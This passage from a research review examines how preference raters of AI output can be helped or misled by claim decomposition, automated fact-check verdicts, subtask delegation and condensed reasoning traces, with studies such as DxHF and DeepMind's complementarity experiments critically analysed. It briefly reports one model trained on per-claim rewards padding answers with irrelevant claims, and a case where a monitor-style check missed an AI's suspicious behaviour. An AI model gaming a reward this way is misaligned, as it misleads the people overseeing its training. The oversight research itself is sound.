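*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) uses atomic claims, which it calls atomic facts, to measure how accurate long AI-written texts are. Atomic facts are similar to the "content units" that researchers were already using in 2004 to compare summaries.

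Whole sentences were too coarse for this purpose, as they were for Krishna and colleagues. ChatGPT's sentences at the time contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40 per cent of them mixed facts supported by the source with unsupported ones.

Min and colleagues asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of facts for each biography, and freelancers corrected the list. Other freelancers then checked each fact against Wikipedia. The score for a response y is:

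f(y) = facts in y that the source supports / all facts in y

Min and colleagues assume that every fact has equal weight, following Krishna and colleagues' work on clauses. ChatGPT scored 58 per cent, and its biographies averaged 155 words and 35 facts. Checking one biography cost about $4.

Facts near the end of a biography were less accurate than facts near the start for all three systems. If that still holds for current models, a rater who reads only the first half of a response will miss more than half of its errors.

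Even short claims can be debatable. Freelancers who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88 to 96 per cent of the facts, depending on which AI system wrote them. They disagreed, for example, on whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. People know him as the inventor of the metal detector, and the title of his Wikipedia article calls him an inventor, but the article also describes one that Alexander Graham Bell built decades earlier.

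### From sentence to claim

After a sentence is split, the pieces often need further work because they make no sense alone. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step procedure that a language model carries out. The table applies it to a sentence that might appear in library response A: "You can renew it as often as you like, unless another reader has reserved it."

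| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Split the sentence into single statements | "You can renew it as often as you like" and "Another reader has reserved it" |
| Replace pronouns and incomplete names | "You can renew a book as often as you like" and "Another reader has reserved the book" |
| Restore relations lost in the split | "You can renew a book as often as you like, unless another reader has reserved it" |
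| Add missing context | The same claim, with "at this library" |
| Check that evidence could settle the claim | Keep it, because the library's rules cover renewals |

Niwa and colleagues name relations of time, cause and comparison, but a condition such as "unless" needs the same treatment. Without the third step, the list would contain a renewal rule with no exception and an unconnected statement that somebody has reserved a book.

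Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, describe a model that splits a sentence into claims only after three other steps. It first removes what cannot be checked, then makes the sentence self-contained, and then lists the relations that the claims must preserve.

Another approach is to split the answer into claims first and repair them afterwards. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Albert Einstein's 1905 theory and his 1921 Nobel Prize. Splitting it at "and" produces a second claim that begins with "He". An automatic check flags that claim because it can't be verified without the first one, and a simple rule replaces "He" with Einstein's name.

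Some ambiguous sentences can be split into claims in more than one way. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". Both companies may have made both advances, or each may have made one. If the context doesn't show which is meant, the paper's method, Claimify, extracts no claims from the sentence. When Claimify adds implied information to a claim, it usually puts the added words in square brackets so readers can see what the model inferred.

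These repairs suit fact-checking better than preference comparison. An ambiguous sentence is a fault in a response, but a rater who sees only the claims won't know the sentence existed, even if a clear claim came from it.

Removing what cannot be checked has a similar drawback. Metropolitansky and Larson's annotators found a factual claim in 63 per cent of the sentences they examined from Microsoft Copilot's answers. A fact-checking tool would drop the other 37 per cent, but a rater might prefer an answer because of an opinion or a piece of advice in one of those sentences.

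### How small a claim should be

Decomposition has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson use the example claim that California and New York introduced a plastic bag ban. It divides easily into one claim for each state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and finally "California exists", which is true but gives the rater no information about the response.

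The number of claims depends heavily on the method used to divide the text. On the test sets that Magomere and colleagues used, a version of the *FActScore* method averaged 22.9 claims per text, their own method 8.1, and a third method 1.7. If a text contains one false statement, and each method keeps it as a single claim, that error makes up about 12 per cent of a list of eight claims but only about 4 per cent of a list of 23.

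Splitting a response into claims doesn't necessarily reduce reading. In an example from Shi and colleagues, their tool splits a 23-word sentence about an actor who also makes films into four claims totaling 25 words. All four begin with "He", and replacing the pronoun with a name would make them longer. At 4.4 claims per sentence, two responses of 40 sentences each would produce about 350 claims. Claims can reduce the rater's work only if they are easier to read or if the interface helps the rater decide which to skip.

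*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this by splitting only complicated sentences. The software maps the people, places and things in a sentence and the connections between them. A model checks the sentence whole if the map forms one compact group, or checks the connections one by one if the map has long chains or separate parts. The model gets the complete sentence in both cases, which preserves negation, quantities and attribution. An interface for raters could also split only complicated sentences.

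### Errors that decomposition introduces

Metropolitansky and Larson tested four methods on the Copilot answers, using GPT-4o both to write the claims and to evaluate them. One method was their own, so the comparison isn't independent, but it shows how the methods trade one kind of error for another.

| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable information captured | Uncheckable information left out |
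|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

About one in nine DnD claims did not follow from the text, so a rater might blame a response for the decomposition tool's error. Almost all VeriScore claims followed from the text, but they left out 44 per cent of the checkable information. A rater working from the list of claims could not catch an error in the omitted information.

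A claim can follow from the text but omit important context. Metropolitansky and Larson describe a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. Someone checking the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" may find that he opposes regulation of AI and call the claim false. To estimate how often missing context changes the verdict, Metropolitansky and Larson ran an automatic fact-checker on each claim and again on a version with all the missing context restored. The verdict changed for 11.5 to 13.5 per cent of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. Some verdicts may have changed only because the longer claims brought up different search results.

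The opposite mistake is to accept pieces that are each correct when the whole is misleading. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a separate category for statements that the evidence supports locally but that omitted context, such as a missing condition, defeats. For example, "You can renew a book" is true under the library's rules but misleads a reader whose book somebody else has reserved.

Newer systems seem to make fewer serious mistakes. *VetScore* (2026) checked the claims from 120 randomly chosen segments of answers about animal health and found problems in 11 segments (9 per cent).

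| Problem | Segments |
|---|---|
| Slightly changed meaning | 5 |
| Incomplete splitting | 3 |
| Unresolved reference, such as a pronoun | 2 |
| Uninformative claim | 1 |

They found no invented or missing information, and correcting the claims changed the scores only slightly. Still, at this rate, two responses of 40 segments each would have about seven flawed segments. A slight change in meaning could decide a close comparison if it affected the only point on which the responses differ.

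Splitting also complicates automatic checking. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting improves checking only when each claim has its own matching evidence.

Even careful splitting only produces claims from what a response says, so it misses omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession after her father's annulment excluded her. A score based on the share of supported facts doesn't fall when a response leaves something out, and may rise if the missing part would have been hard to get right.

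Irrelevant claims have the opposite effect, because the scoring gives credit for text the reader doesn't need. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) removed irrelevant claims from the scoring in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, and precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. One model had been trained with a reward for every supported claim, relevant or not, and 36 per cent of its biographies contained irrelevant claims.

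### The library example as lists of claims

The table assumes a careful tool that keeps conditions and resolves pronouns. The rater has both lists but not the library's rules.

| Fault | Claims from A | Claims from B | What the rater can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The differing error | "Loans last 21 days" | "Loans last 28 days" | Two figures that conflict |
| The shared error | "You can renew a book as often as you like" | "There is no limit on renewals" | Two claims that agree |
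| The omission | "You cannot renew a book that another reader has reserved" | None | A rule that B lacks |
| The contradiction | "Late fees stop at £10" and "A book returned 24 days late costs £12" | "Late fees stop at £10" | £10 twice and £12 once |
| The guess | "DVD loans last 7 days" | None | An ordinary statement of fact |

The lists make the contradiction easier to find than it was in separate segments, because A's two claims about fees are closer together and B's list reminds the rater again of the £10 limit. The shared error is no easier to catch, and the guess looks as certain as any other claim.

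A less careful tool could change which response looks better. If it dropped the exception for reserved books, A would lose a real advantage over B. If it split the DVD sentence into "The library lends DVDs" and "DVD loans last 7 days", A's list would gain another entry with no basis in the rules, making A look even more complete.

### How DxHF displays claims

DxHF applies decomposition to preference comparisons. The rater first sees two full responses and is asked which is better. Clicking a "decompose" button moves the responses to the outer edges and opens two lists of claims between them. The rater can collapse the lists to return to the plain text.

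GPT-4o writes the claims one sentence at a time. Shi and colleagues wanted it to use only words from the original, although it sometimes adds or changes a few. The restriction limits invented wording but leaves pronouns in place and lost connections unrestored. The method can also produce near duplicates, such as "driver must have his or her own ideas about what to do" and "driver must have ideas about what to do", which both come from one example in the prompt.

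DxHF keeps sentences that a fact-checking tool would discard. One example in the instructions splits a recipe step into "You can then add water" and "You can mix everything until you have a firm dough". These aren't factual claims in the usual sense, but they affect whether the response is helpful.

A second model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the conversation, and the interface fades less relevant claims to a lighter but still legible grey. Claims stay in their original order unless the rater clicks a button to sort them by relevance. Fading might help because much of an AI answer can be supplementary. Niwa and colleagues' annotators labelled 1,913 claims from AI answers and judged that 25 per cent directly answered the question, 65 per cent gave supplementary information and 9 per cent were irrelevant.

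However, the interface fades claims based on their relevance, not their accuracy, so it can fade a false claim that seems to be a side issue. In the library example, the new member didn't ask about DVDs, so the interface might fade A's guess about them.

The software also links claims in A to claims in B when their embeddings are similar. GPT-4o labels each link with a keyword that summarises what the two claims share. Hovering over the keyword highlights both claims and the passages they came from. A link labelled "loan period" could join A's claim of 21 days to B's claim of 28 days, so the rater would not have to search for the matching sentence.

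The rater compares a claim directly with its counterpart, or considers it alone if it has none, a case that Shi and colleagues write as p(cᵢᵃ, * | Q). A's rule on reserved books might have no link, which would suggest that B omitted it. A's claim about DVDs might also have no link, even though B has omitted nothing that the rules contain on that point.

Links don't join claims within one response, so nothing connects A's £10 limit to its £12 fee, but both could link to B's claim about the £10 limit. Raters can group links that have the same keyword, so if the model gave both links the same label, such as "late fee", hovering over that label would highlight A's two contradictory claims.

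### The simulated raters

Shi and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated raters. GPT-4o scored how helpful a text was, from 0 to 1. A baseline rater used one score for each full response, while three others used scores for individual claims:

- One used every claim.
- One used only claims with a relevance of at least 0.3.
- One used those relevant claims and added the scores of closely linked claims.

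The simulation then turned the two totals, s(A) and s(B), into a probability of choosing A:

P(A preferred over B) = exp(β·s(A)) / (exp(β·s(A)) + exp(β·s(B)))

The parameter β, called rationality, controls how consistently the simulated rater chooses the response with the higher score. At β = 0, the rater chooses at random. If A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.6, the rater chooses A about 60 per cent of the time at β = 2 and 88 per cent at β = 10. A high β doesn't improve the scores, so if the worse response has the higher score, the rater will choose it very reliably.

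On 50 pairs of responses, all three claim-based raters beat the baseline when β was below 2. The rater that used both relevance and links was the most accurate at every level of rationality. Accuracy with decomposition levelled off once β rose above 3, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the simulation treating every claim as equally important.

A discrepancy in the method makes these results hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe the score of a decomposed response as an average over its claims, but the formula they print is a sum:

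s(A) = Σ s(cᵢᵃ)

Summing claim scores can favour the response with more claims. Suppose A has 12 claims that each score 0.5 and B has nine that each score 0.6. A has the higher sum, 6.0 against 5.4, despite its lower average. At β = 2, a simulated rater chooses A 45 per cent of the time when scores are averaged and 77 per cent when they are summed. Near-duplicate claims would make this worse.

Adding up claim scores would also make decomposition look helpful to uncertain raters even if the claims revealed nothing new. Suppose the better response leads by 0.1 when GPT-4o scores the full texts, which the baseline rater uses, and by 0.1 on each of ten claims, which add up to a lead of 1.0 for the other rater. At β = 1, the baseline rater picks the better response 52 per cent of the time and the other rater picks it 73 per cent of the time, because the larger numbers have the same effect as raising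 β.

This would produce the early lead for decomposition seen in the results, and its later leveling off. If the program actually used averages, neither problem arises. Until someone repeats the simulation with averages, it is weak evidence for decomposition, and the experiments with people matter more.

### The experiments with people

Shi and colleagues recruited 160 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person made five comparisons on a plain screen and five with DxHF, and about half used DxHF first. Participants chose the more helpful response and rated their certainty from 1 to 5.

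| | Plain screen | DxHF |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the existing label | 61.6% | 66.3% |
| Average time per comparison | – | 18 seconds longer |

The gain of 4.7 percentage points, or about 38 more matching choices out of 800, was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra time came from learning the tool and examining its features. The extra time could also explain some of the gain, since people who spend longer on a comparison may choose better on any screen. A third group that had to spend 18 seconds more on the plain screen would help separate the effect of the tool from the effect of time.

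The gain rose to 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues excluded people who had rated their certainty as 5, leaving 138 participants. They see this as support for the simulation's finding that decomposition helps uncertain raters most. But participants rated their certainty after using each interface, so the interface may have affected who counted as uncertain. If the 6.4-point gain covers all of the remaining participants' answers, the 22 people excluded must have done about six points worse with DxHF, a difference of only about seven answers that could easily be chance.

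Participants' comments were mostly favourable. Many liked DxHF for complicated questions and preferred the plain screen for simple ones, where some found the extra information distracting.

In a second experiment, 36 people each made three comparisons with the full interface, three without links and three without fading.

| Version | Usefulness, out of 5 | Choices that matched the label |
|---|---|---|
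| Full DxHF | 4.31 | 66.7% |
| Without links | 3.94 | 65.7% |
| Without fading | 3.81 | 63% |

The differences in usefulness were statistically significant. The differences in accuracy are tiny. The percentages correspond to 72 matching choices out of 108 with the full version, 71 without the links and 68 without the fading. The experiment had no plain screen and no version that kept the links and fading but used the original sentences, so it can't show whether rewriting sentences as claims contributed to the gain in the main experiment.

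### What the gain in accuracy means

These experiments measured accuracy as agreement with the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. The labels record which response people found more helpful. A participant could match the label after missing every factual error, or disagree with it because they noticed an error the original rater overlooked. The responses had no planted errors, so the experiments don't measure how often participants caught errors or flagged correct claims as wrong.

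Shi and colleagues also found that DxHF reduced the variation between participants' choices and brought those choices closer to the consensus. This could be because participants understood the responses better, or because they all followed the same model's estimates of which claims were relevant.

The main experiment used only ten pairs, and its 160 participants don't make up for that. Shi and colleagues removed questions that required specialist knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal. Raters often have to judge unfamiliar topics, and a list of claims might help them less there because they still wouldn't know which were true.

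They also removed pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, to keep people from favouring the longer answer. As a result, the study didn't test how DxHF affects that common shortcut. DxHF might expose padding by fading it, or make a long response look stronger by giving it a longer list of claims. In the library example, response A is less accurate but would probably have the longer list.

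Shi and colleagues excluded raters who spent less than 10 seconds per response, so the experiment didn't include the most hurried ones. They also removed responses of fewer than five sentences, but that minimum is far below the length of a research report. Raters might rely much more heavily on the fading when there are hundreds of claims on the screen.

Nobody measured whether participants read faded claims less carefully, which is the most direct way DxHF could cause displacement. An experiment could test this by planting errors in claims that appear dark to some raters and faded to others. Eye tracking would also show whether raters returned to the original responses at the edges of the screen. Without such evidence, the higher accuracy is compatible with participants reading the dark claims better and everything else worse.

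### Preferences that concern the whole text

A list of claims leaves out much of what makes one response better than another. Two recipes could produce nearly identical claims even if one were clear and the other rambling. Shi and colleagues warn that DxHF is poorly suited to overall judgements of coherence, tone or style. One participant said its danger is "that you do not read the text as a whole".

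Defenders can point out that the full responses stay on the screen and that DxHF keeps the claims in their original order by default. They can also argue that overall impressions sometimes mislead readers. In the library example, response A seems complete, but separating the claims makes it easier to notice that A contradicts itself about late fees.

Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on what the labels are for. Removing tone and style may help raters judge which response is more accurate, but a judgement based mainly on claims doesn't measure which response people would rather receive. Researchers who want to know both could have raters judge accuracy from the lists of claims and, separately, everything else from the original texts.

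When raters compare lists of claims, the reward model still normally learns from the full responses. If a rater chooses a response for its claims without noticing that its tone is condescending, training on that label also rewards the tone.

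## Checking claims with machine-supplied evidence and verdicts

Raters given a list of claims still have to work out which are true, so some interfaces add an automatic fact-check. Software searches for sources on each claim, and the screen shows some or all of what the software produces at each step.

| What the screen can show | Example for library response A's claim that loans last 21 days |
|---|---|
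| Search results | A list of web pages, including the library's page on borrowing |
| Quotations | "Books are due back after 28 days" |
| Reasoning | The library's page gives 28 days, so the claim is wrong |
| Verdict | Inaccurate |
| Confidence | High (90%) |

Search results and quotations are evidence, which a rater can compare with the claim to reach a conclusion without knowing the tool's conclusion. A verdict is a tool's statement that a claim or response is right or wrong, and a rater can adopt it without reading anything else. Error highlights are also verdicts, shown as colour instead of words. Reasoning falls in between because it cites the evidence but is written to support one conclusion.

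### Adding one layer at a time

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested different combinations of these layers in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

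The researchers also trained a fact-checking model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2024. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out word-for-word quotations, explains what they show and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. The model's confidence was the share of remaining runs with that verdict. For example, if the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 remaining runs, confidence was 0.61.

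Across all the sentences, the AI's verdicts were right 87.7 per cent of the time, while people working without help averaged 75.1 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, and people did better. Using people's majority ratings for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the cut-off using the same data, so that figure may be too high.

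The main test of what raters should see used the 280 sentences. Ten separate groups of people from Prolific rated them, one without help and nine with different displays. Everyone who saw the AI's output also saw warnings that it could be wrong.

| Display | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
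| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, with confidence added | – | 84% | about 46% |
| Two reports arguing opposite sides | 64.9% | – | – |

The paper shows the two approximate figures only in a chart. The 45 per cent follows from the other figures in its row, and the 46 per cent from the size of the effect in the researchers' statistical model. One caption gives accuracy without help as 69.3 per cent, but the statistical tests use 67.3 per cent, which also fits the split between sentences the AI got right and wrong.

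Only search results with quotations raised accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). That result is less secure than it looks, because the researchers compared each of nine displays with no help. If no display had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would reach p = 0.023 or lower by chance about 19 per cent of the time. Search results with quotations also did significantly better than only two of the other eight displays.

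The evidence that verdicts can do harm is stronger. People shown reasoning and verdicts did much better than the unaided group when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong (p < 0.001), so the average hardly changed. The warnings did not prevent this over-reliance. In a further test, the researchers offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. When the AI was wrong, people who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than an unaided group offered the same bonus.

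Quotations may have been safer because the AI can find a good source and then draw the wrong conclusion from it, while a rater who sees only the source can still get the answer right. But Jain and colleagues divided the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the quotations were, so their results don't show how well people cope with misleading quotations.

The results also don't separate the detection rate from false alarms. Every display increased the time people spent on each sentence, and search results alone increased it most, so the results don't suggest that evidence saves reading.

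### How often the AI must be right

As with the highlights in *HoT*, whether verdicts help overall depends on how often the AI is right. If p is the share of sentences on which the AI is right, the figures above give these accuracies:

- no help: 71.3p + 61.5(1 − p)
- search results and quotations: 79.3p + 64.0(1 − p)
- everything, including confidence: 84p + 46(1 − p)

The fullest display does as well as no help when the AI is right about 55 per cent of the time (15.5 / 28.2), and as well as quotations when it is right about 79 per cent of the time (18 / 22.7). The AI was right on 60.5 per cent of the 280 sentences, so the fullest display was slightly better than no help and worse than quotations.

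On an ordinary mix of sentences, the AI's accuracy would exceed both thresholds, which seems to favour the fullest display, but the calculation is less reliable there because its rates come from sentences the AI found difficult. At an AI accuracy of 87.7 per cent, for example, the formula predicts that people without help would score about 70 per cent, but they scored 75.1.

Higher accuracy can also hide a loss, as it did with those highlights. If the AI is right on 90 of 100 sentences, people with the fullest display would judge about four more of those 90 correctly than people with quotations, but about two fewer of the other ten. The four extra correct judgements only confirm verdicts that were already right, while the two lost ones are AI errors that a person would have corrected, and correcting such errors is the main reason to involve a person.

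Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found a similar trade-off in an older experiment with a much weaker model, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 crowd workers, in five groups of 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some workers saw ten passages from Wikipedia. Others saw a short explanation from GPT-3.5 that included its verdict, which was right 78 per cent of the time.

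| Display | Explanation right | Explanation wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | – |

Overall accuracy was almost the same with passages (73 per cent) as with explanations (74 per cent). By the same calculation as before, explanations give higher accuracy than passages only if the explanations are right more than about 70 per cent of the time.

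The explanations saved time. The ten passages came to about 1,880 words, and people spent two and a half minutes on each claim, so they would have had to read about 740 words a minute to finish them all. Most people must have skimmed, probably with help from the keywords the interface highlighted. Even so, the passages left people less exposed to the model's mistakes than its explanations did.

Adding passages to an explanation did not clearly fix the problem. People can still follow a wrong verdict when they have the evidence in front of them. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw both scored 43 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw only the passages. With only 16 people in each group, that gap could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the DeepMind result.

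### Practised raters

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment and opened it to anyone in their pool, including people who had done the task before. People without help now scored 74.1 per cent on the 280 sentences, slightly more than the earlier group had scored with quotations. Quotations no longer changed accuracy significantly, and the fullest display reduced it to 70.0 per cent (p = 0.004).

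One explanation is that practised raters have learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's searches add little, while its wrong verdicts can still mislead them. But the researchers did not assign practice at random. People who returned to the task may have been better at it from the start, and some may have seen the same sentences before. To test the effect of practice, researchers could give several training sessions to a randomly chosen group of raters, then compare the displays separately within the trained and untrained groups.

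The later result probably matters more for preference comparisons, since many raters do that work for months. The raters in Google's pilot on comparing summaries had at least six months' experience. A display that helps newcomers could make experienced raters worse at the task, and a company would miss this if it tested the display only on new recruits.

### Offering more than one answer

Designers can try to reduce people's reliance on a verdict by showing an alternative beside it. Si and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate one argument that each claim was true and another that it was false. Compared with showing a single explanation, this raised people's accuracy from 35 to 56 per cent when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent when it was right. People had to decide which argument was better, and the argument for the wrong side could be convincing.

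The DeepMind version had a similar weakness. Showing people two full reports with opposite conclusions neither helped them when the AI was right nor hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the reports, which were twice as long as the next longest display. They also had not trained the model to argue both sides, and a model trained to do so might produce more effective reports.

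In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried a shorter alternative, showing people the two answers that GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a brief explanation. The questions came from existing tests of knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long documents and detecting deception. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The model alone scored 37.7 per cent.

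Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, so the suggestions gave people little help in catching its mistakes. Xu and colleagues call this pattern over-reliance, although people did no worse on average than they had without the suggestions. People also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

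In a preference comparison, the order of the two suggestions could therefore matter as much as their content. If the software listed "28 days" first and "21 days" second, most raters might accept 28 without opening the library's rules. They would be right in this case, but they would also have accepted 21 if it had been listed first.

### Letting software choose what people check

Xu and colleagues also tested subtask delegation, in which software breaks a question into smaller ones and gives people only those it answers with low confidence. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine subtasks, answered them and rated its confidence in each answer. People answered the subtasks rated below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined the subtask answers into a final answer.

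Delegation raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required web searches. It made no difference on the three tests of deception and lowered accuracy by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough because the 122 questions were spread across eight tests.

The failure on deception is the most relevant to comparing responses. In one kind of test, people had to judge whether an AI system in a conversation was behaving suspiciously. When the conversation was about gardening, the software produced subtasks about gardening advice and none about the AI's behaviour. A tool that splits two library responses into claims could fail in the same way, by checking whether each statement about loans or fees is true but not whether response B leaves out a rule that a new member needs.

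Delegation can also shift attention away from errors, because people have a reason to look closely at the subtasks they receive but may not check a confident answer that is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers across much of their material, and that it distinguished between them no better than chance on the deception tests.

The paper reports that delegation did not show the same uneven gains as the two-answer display, and attributes this to people not seeing the model's answers. But it also describes a screen that showed people the model's proposed answers to the subtasks, so it is unclear which design difference explains the result.

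### Lower trust, similar edits

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that made people more suspicious of AI output, which might seem to be a remedy for relying on it too much. The interface breaks an AI answer and the research papers behind it into claims and evidence, then matches those from the answer with those from the papers. It shows which claims in the answer have no support and which claims in the papers the answer leaves out.

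Twenty-six researchers each edited AI-written text in two tasks, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations. They trusted the AI significantly less after using PaperTrail, but neither their confidence in their finished text nor the amount of AI text they kept changed measurably. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the lack of change to the effort of editing and the limited time. Participants liked the idea of a detailed breakdown, but the extra information cluttered the screen.

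The measure of reliance may have missed some improvements. The researchers used edit distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. In a 2,000-character answer, correcting "21 days" to "28 days" would change the score by only about 0.05 per cent, even if that were the most important figure. Rewriting a correct paragraph in a different style would change the score far more. People may therefore have caught more errors even though they did not rewrite much more of the text.

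Even so, the study gives reason not to use trust as a measure of success. A preference rater who has become suspicious of both responses still has to choose one, and may make the same choice as before unless the suspicion leads them to check the right claims.

### A fact-check of the library example

The table below shows what a rater would see if an automatic fact-check found the right library's rules and read them correctly.

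| Fault | Quotations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The differing error | The 28-day rule | A's claim is inaccurate, B's is accurate |
| The shared error | The two-renewal rule | Inaccurate in both |
| The omission | The reserved-books rule, beside A's claim | A's claim is accurate, nothing for B |
| The contradiction | The 50p daily rate and the £10 limit | The £12 fee is inaccurate |
| The guess | Nothing on DVDs | The 7-day loan is unsupported |

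A correct fact-check reveals every fault except the omission. PaperTrail's method would also reveal the omission, because it checks the source for claims missing from the answer.

Evidence and verdicts differ most when the fact-check is wrong. Suppose the search finds a different library's page, which says DVD loans last 7 days. A careful rater who sees the quotation and its source can notice that the page belongs to another library. A verdict of "accurate" alone hides the mistake and makes A's guess look like an advantage over B.

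Like support highlights, quotations can mislead if the software selects the 50p rate but not the £10 limit. Seeing the full search results would help only if the rater opened the library's page and read on.

### From single sentences to two long responses

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two long responses. Jain and colleagues used single sentences because their truth was easier to establish. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project before its results were ready, Bridgers said that the truth in fact-checking is "arguably more objective than preference or quality judgments". The researchers also removed sentences without factual content, but a preference rater has to weigh advice, tone and organisation too.

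The time needed to check many claims is another obstacle. People spent two and a half minutes per claim when they used Wikipedia passages. At that rate, checking one claim from each sentence in two 40-sentence responses would take more than three hours. With explanations, it would take about 80 minutes. The raters who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues had 10 to 15 minutes per pair, enough to check four to six claims with passages.

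Raters would therefore have to choose which claims to check. If the list included verdicts, most people would probably open the claims labelled inaccurate and skip those labelled accurate. If the AI were wrong as often as it was on the DeepMind sentences, about ten of the 80 verdicts would be wrong, and raters would be most likely to miss any false claims labelled accurate. Verdicts could then do more harm than in the experiments, where people had to consider every sentence.

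Comparing two responses can reveal a wrong verdict that checking a single sentence would not, but only where the responses conflict. If one response gives 21 days, the other gives 28 days, and the software calls both accurate, the rater can see that at least one verdict is wrong. If both responses include unlimited renewals and the software wrongly accepts the claim in each, the rater sees no contradiction.

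The DeepMind results support giving preference raters quotations before verdicts, at least where the AI is often wrong, but the size of any benefit is uncertain. A direct test would give raters pairs of long responses with planted errors and let them decide which claims to open. One group would see quotations, another would see quotations and verdicts, and a third would have only an ordinary search engine. Recording which claims each rater opened would help show whether raters missed an error because they misjudged the evidence or because they never looked at it.

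## Folding and restructuring reasoning traces

Like evidence, a reasoning trace is useless to a rater who never opens it. Traces can also be very long. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small model whose traces on mathematical questions averaged over 15,000 tokens, or perhaps 10,000 words. Reading two traces of that length would take well over an hour, several times as long as Lv and colleagues' raters had for a whole comparison.

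Designers can show less of a reasoning trace, or keep most of it and change the layout. The experiments below mostly test new layouts, so they provide little direct evidence about folding.

### Five ways to display a trace

An interface can hide a reasoning trace completely, fold it behind a heading that opens with a click, or replace it with a summary. It can also show the trace one step at a time, or redraw it as a graph or timeline. Some products combine these, for example by folding a summary.

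In the library example, suppose A's trace includes "The rules don't cover DVDs. Many libraries lend them for a week, so I'll say 7 days." The final answer gives only the 7-day loan period for DVDs.

| Display | What the rater sees of the guess |
|---|---|
| Hidden | Nothing |
| Folded | A heading such as "Reasoning", with the guess one click away |
| Summary | Perhaps "Works out loan periods for books and DVDs" |
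| One step at a time | The full guess, on reaching that step |
| Graph or timeline | Perhaps a box labelled "DVD loans: 7 days", with the original text behind it |

A summary can accurately report that the model worked out a loan period for DVDs but leave out the doubt about that figure. A graph can have the same problem if its labels include only the figure.

Raters can find the other four faults from the final answers, which stay on the screen. Folding might help them do so by leaving more time to read the answers.

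### What chat products show

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) compares how seven companies displayed reasoning traces in March 2026, both in their chat products and in the APIs that other developers use to access the models.

| Company | Chat product | API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary | Full trace |
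| xAI | Summary | No trace |
| DeepSeek | Full trace | Full trace |
| Qwen | Full trace | Full trace |
| Mistral | Full trace | Full trace |

Here, "summary" means text that the model's developer controls and that does not reproduce the reasoning trace word for word. If a rating tool receives only a summary through the API, raters who expand the folded section will not see the original reasoning. A developer that rates its own models can show its raters more of the trace.

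Showing a full trace for one company's model and only a summary for another's could also bias comparisons between them. The rater can find admitted guesses only in the full trace, so the model with that trace could lose because its guess was visible.

### How often people open a trace

If the rater has no rules to check, the detection rate for A's guess depends on two things:

detection rate = share of raters who open the trace × share of those who notice the guess

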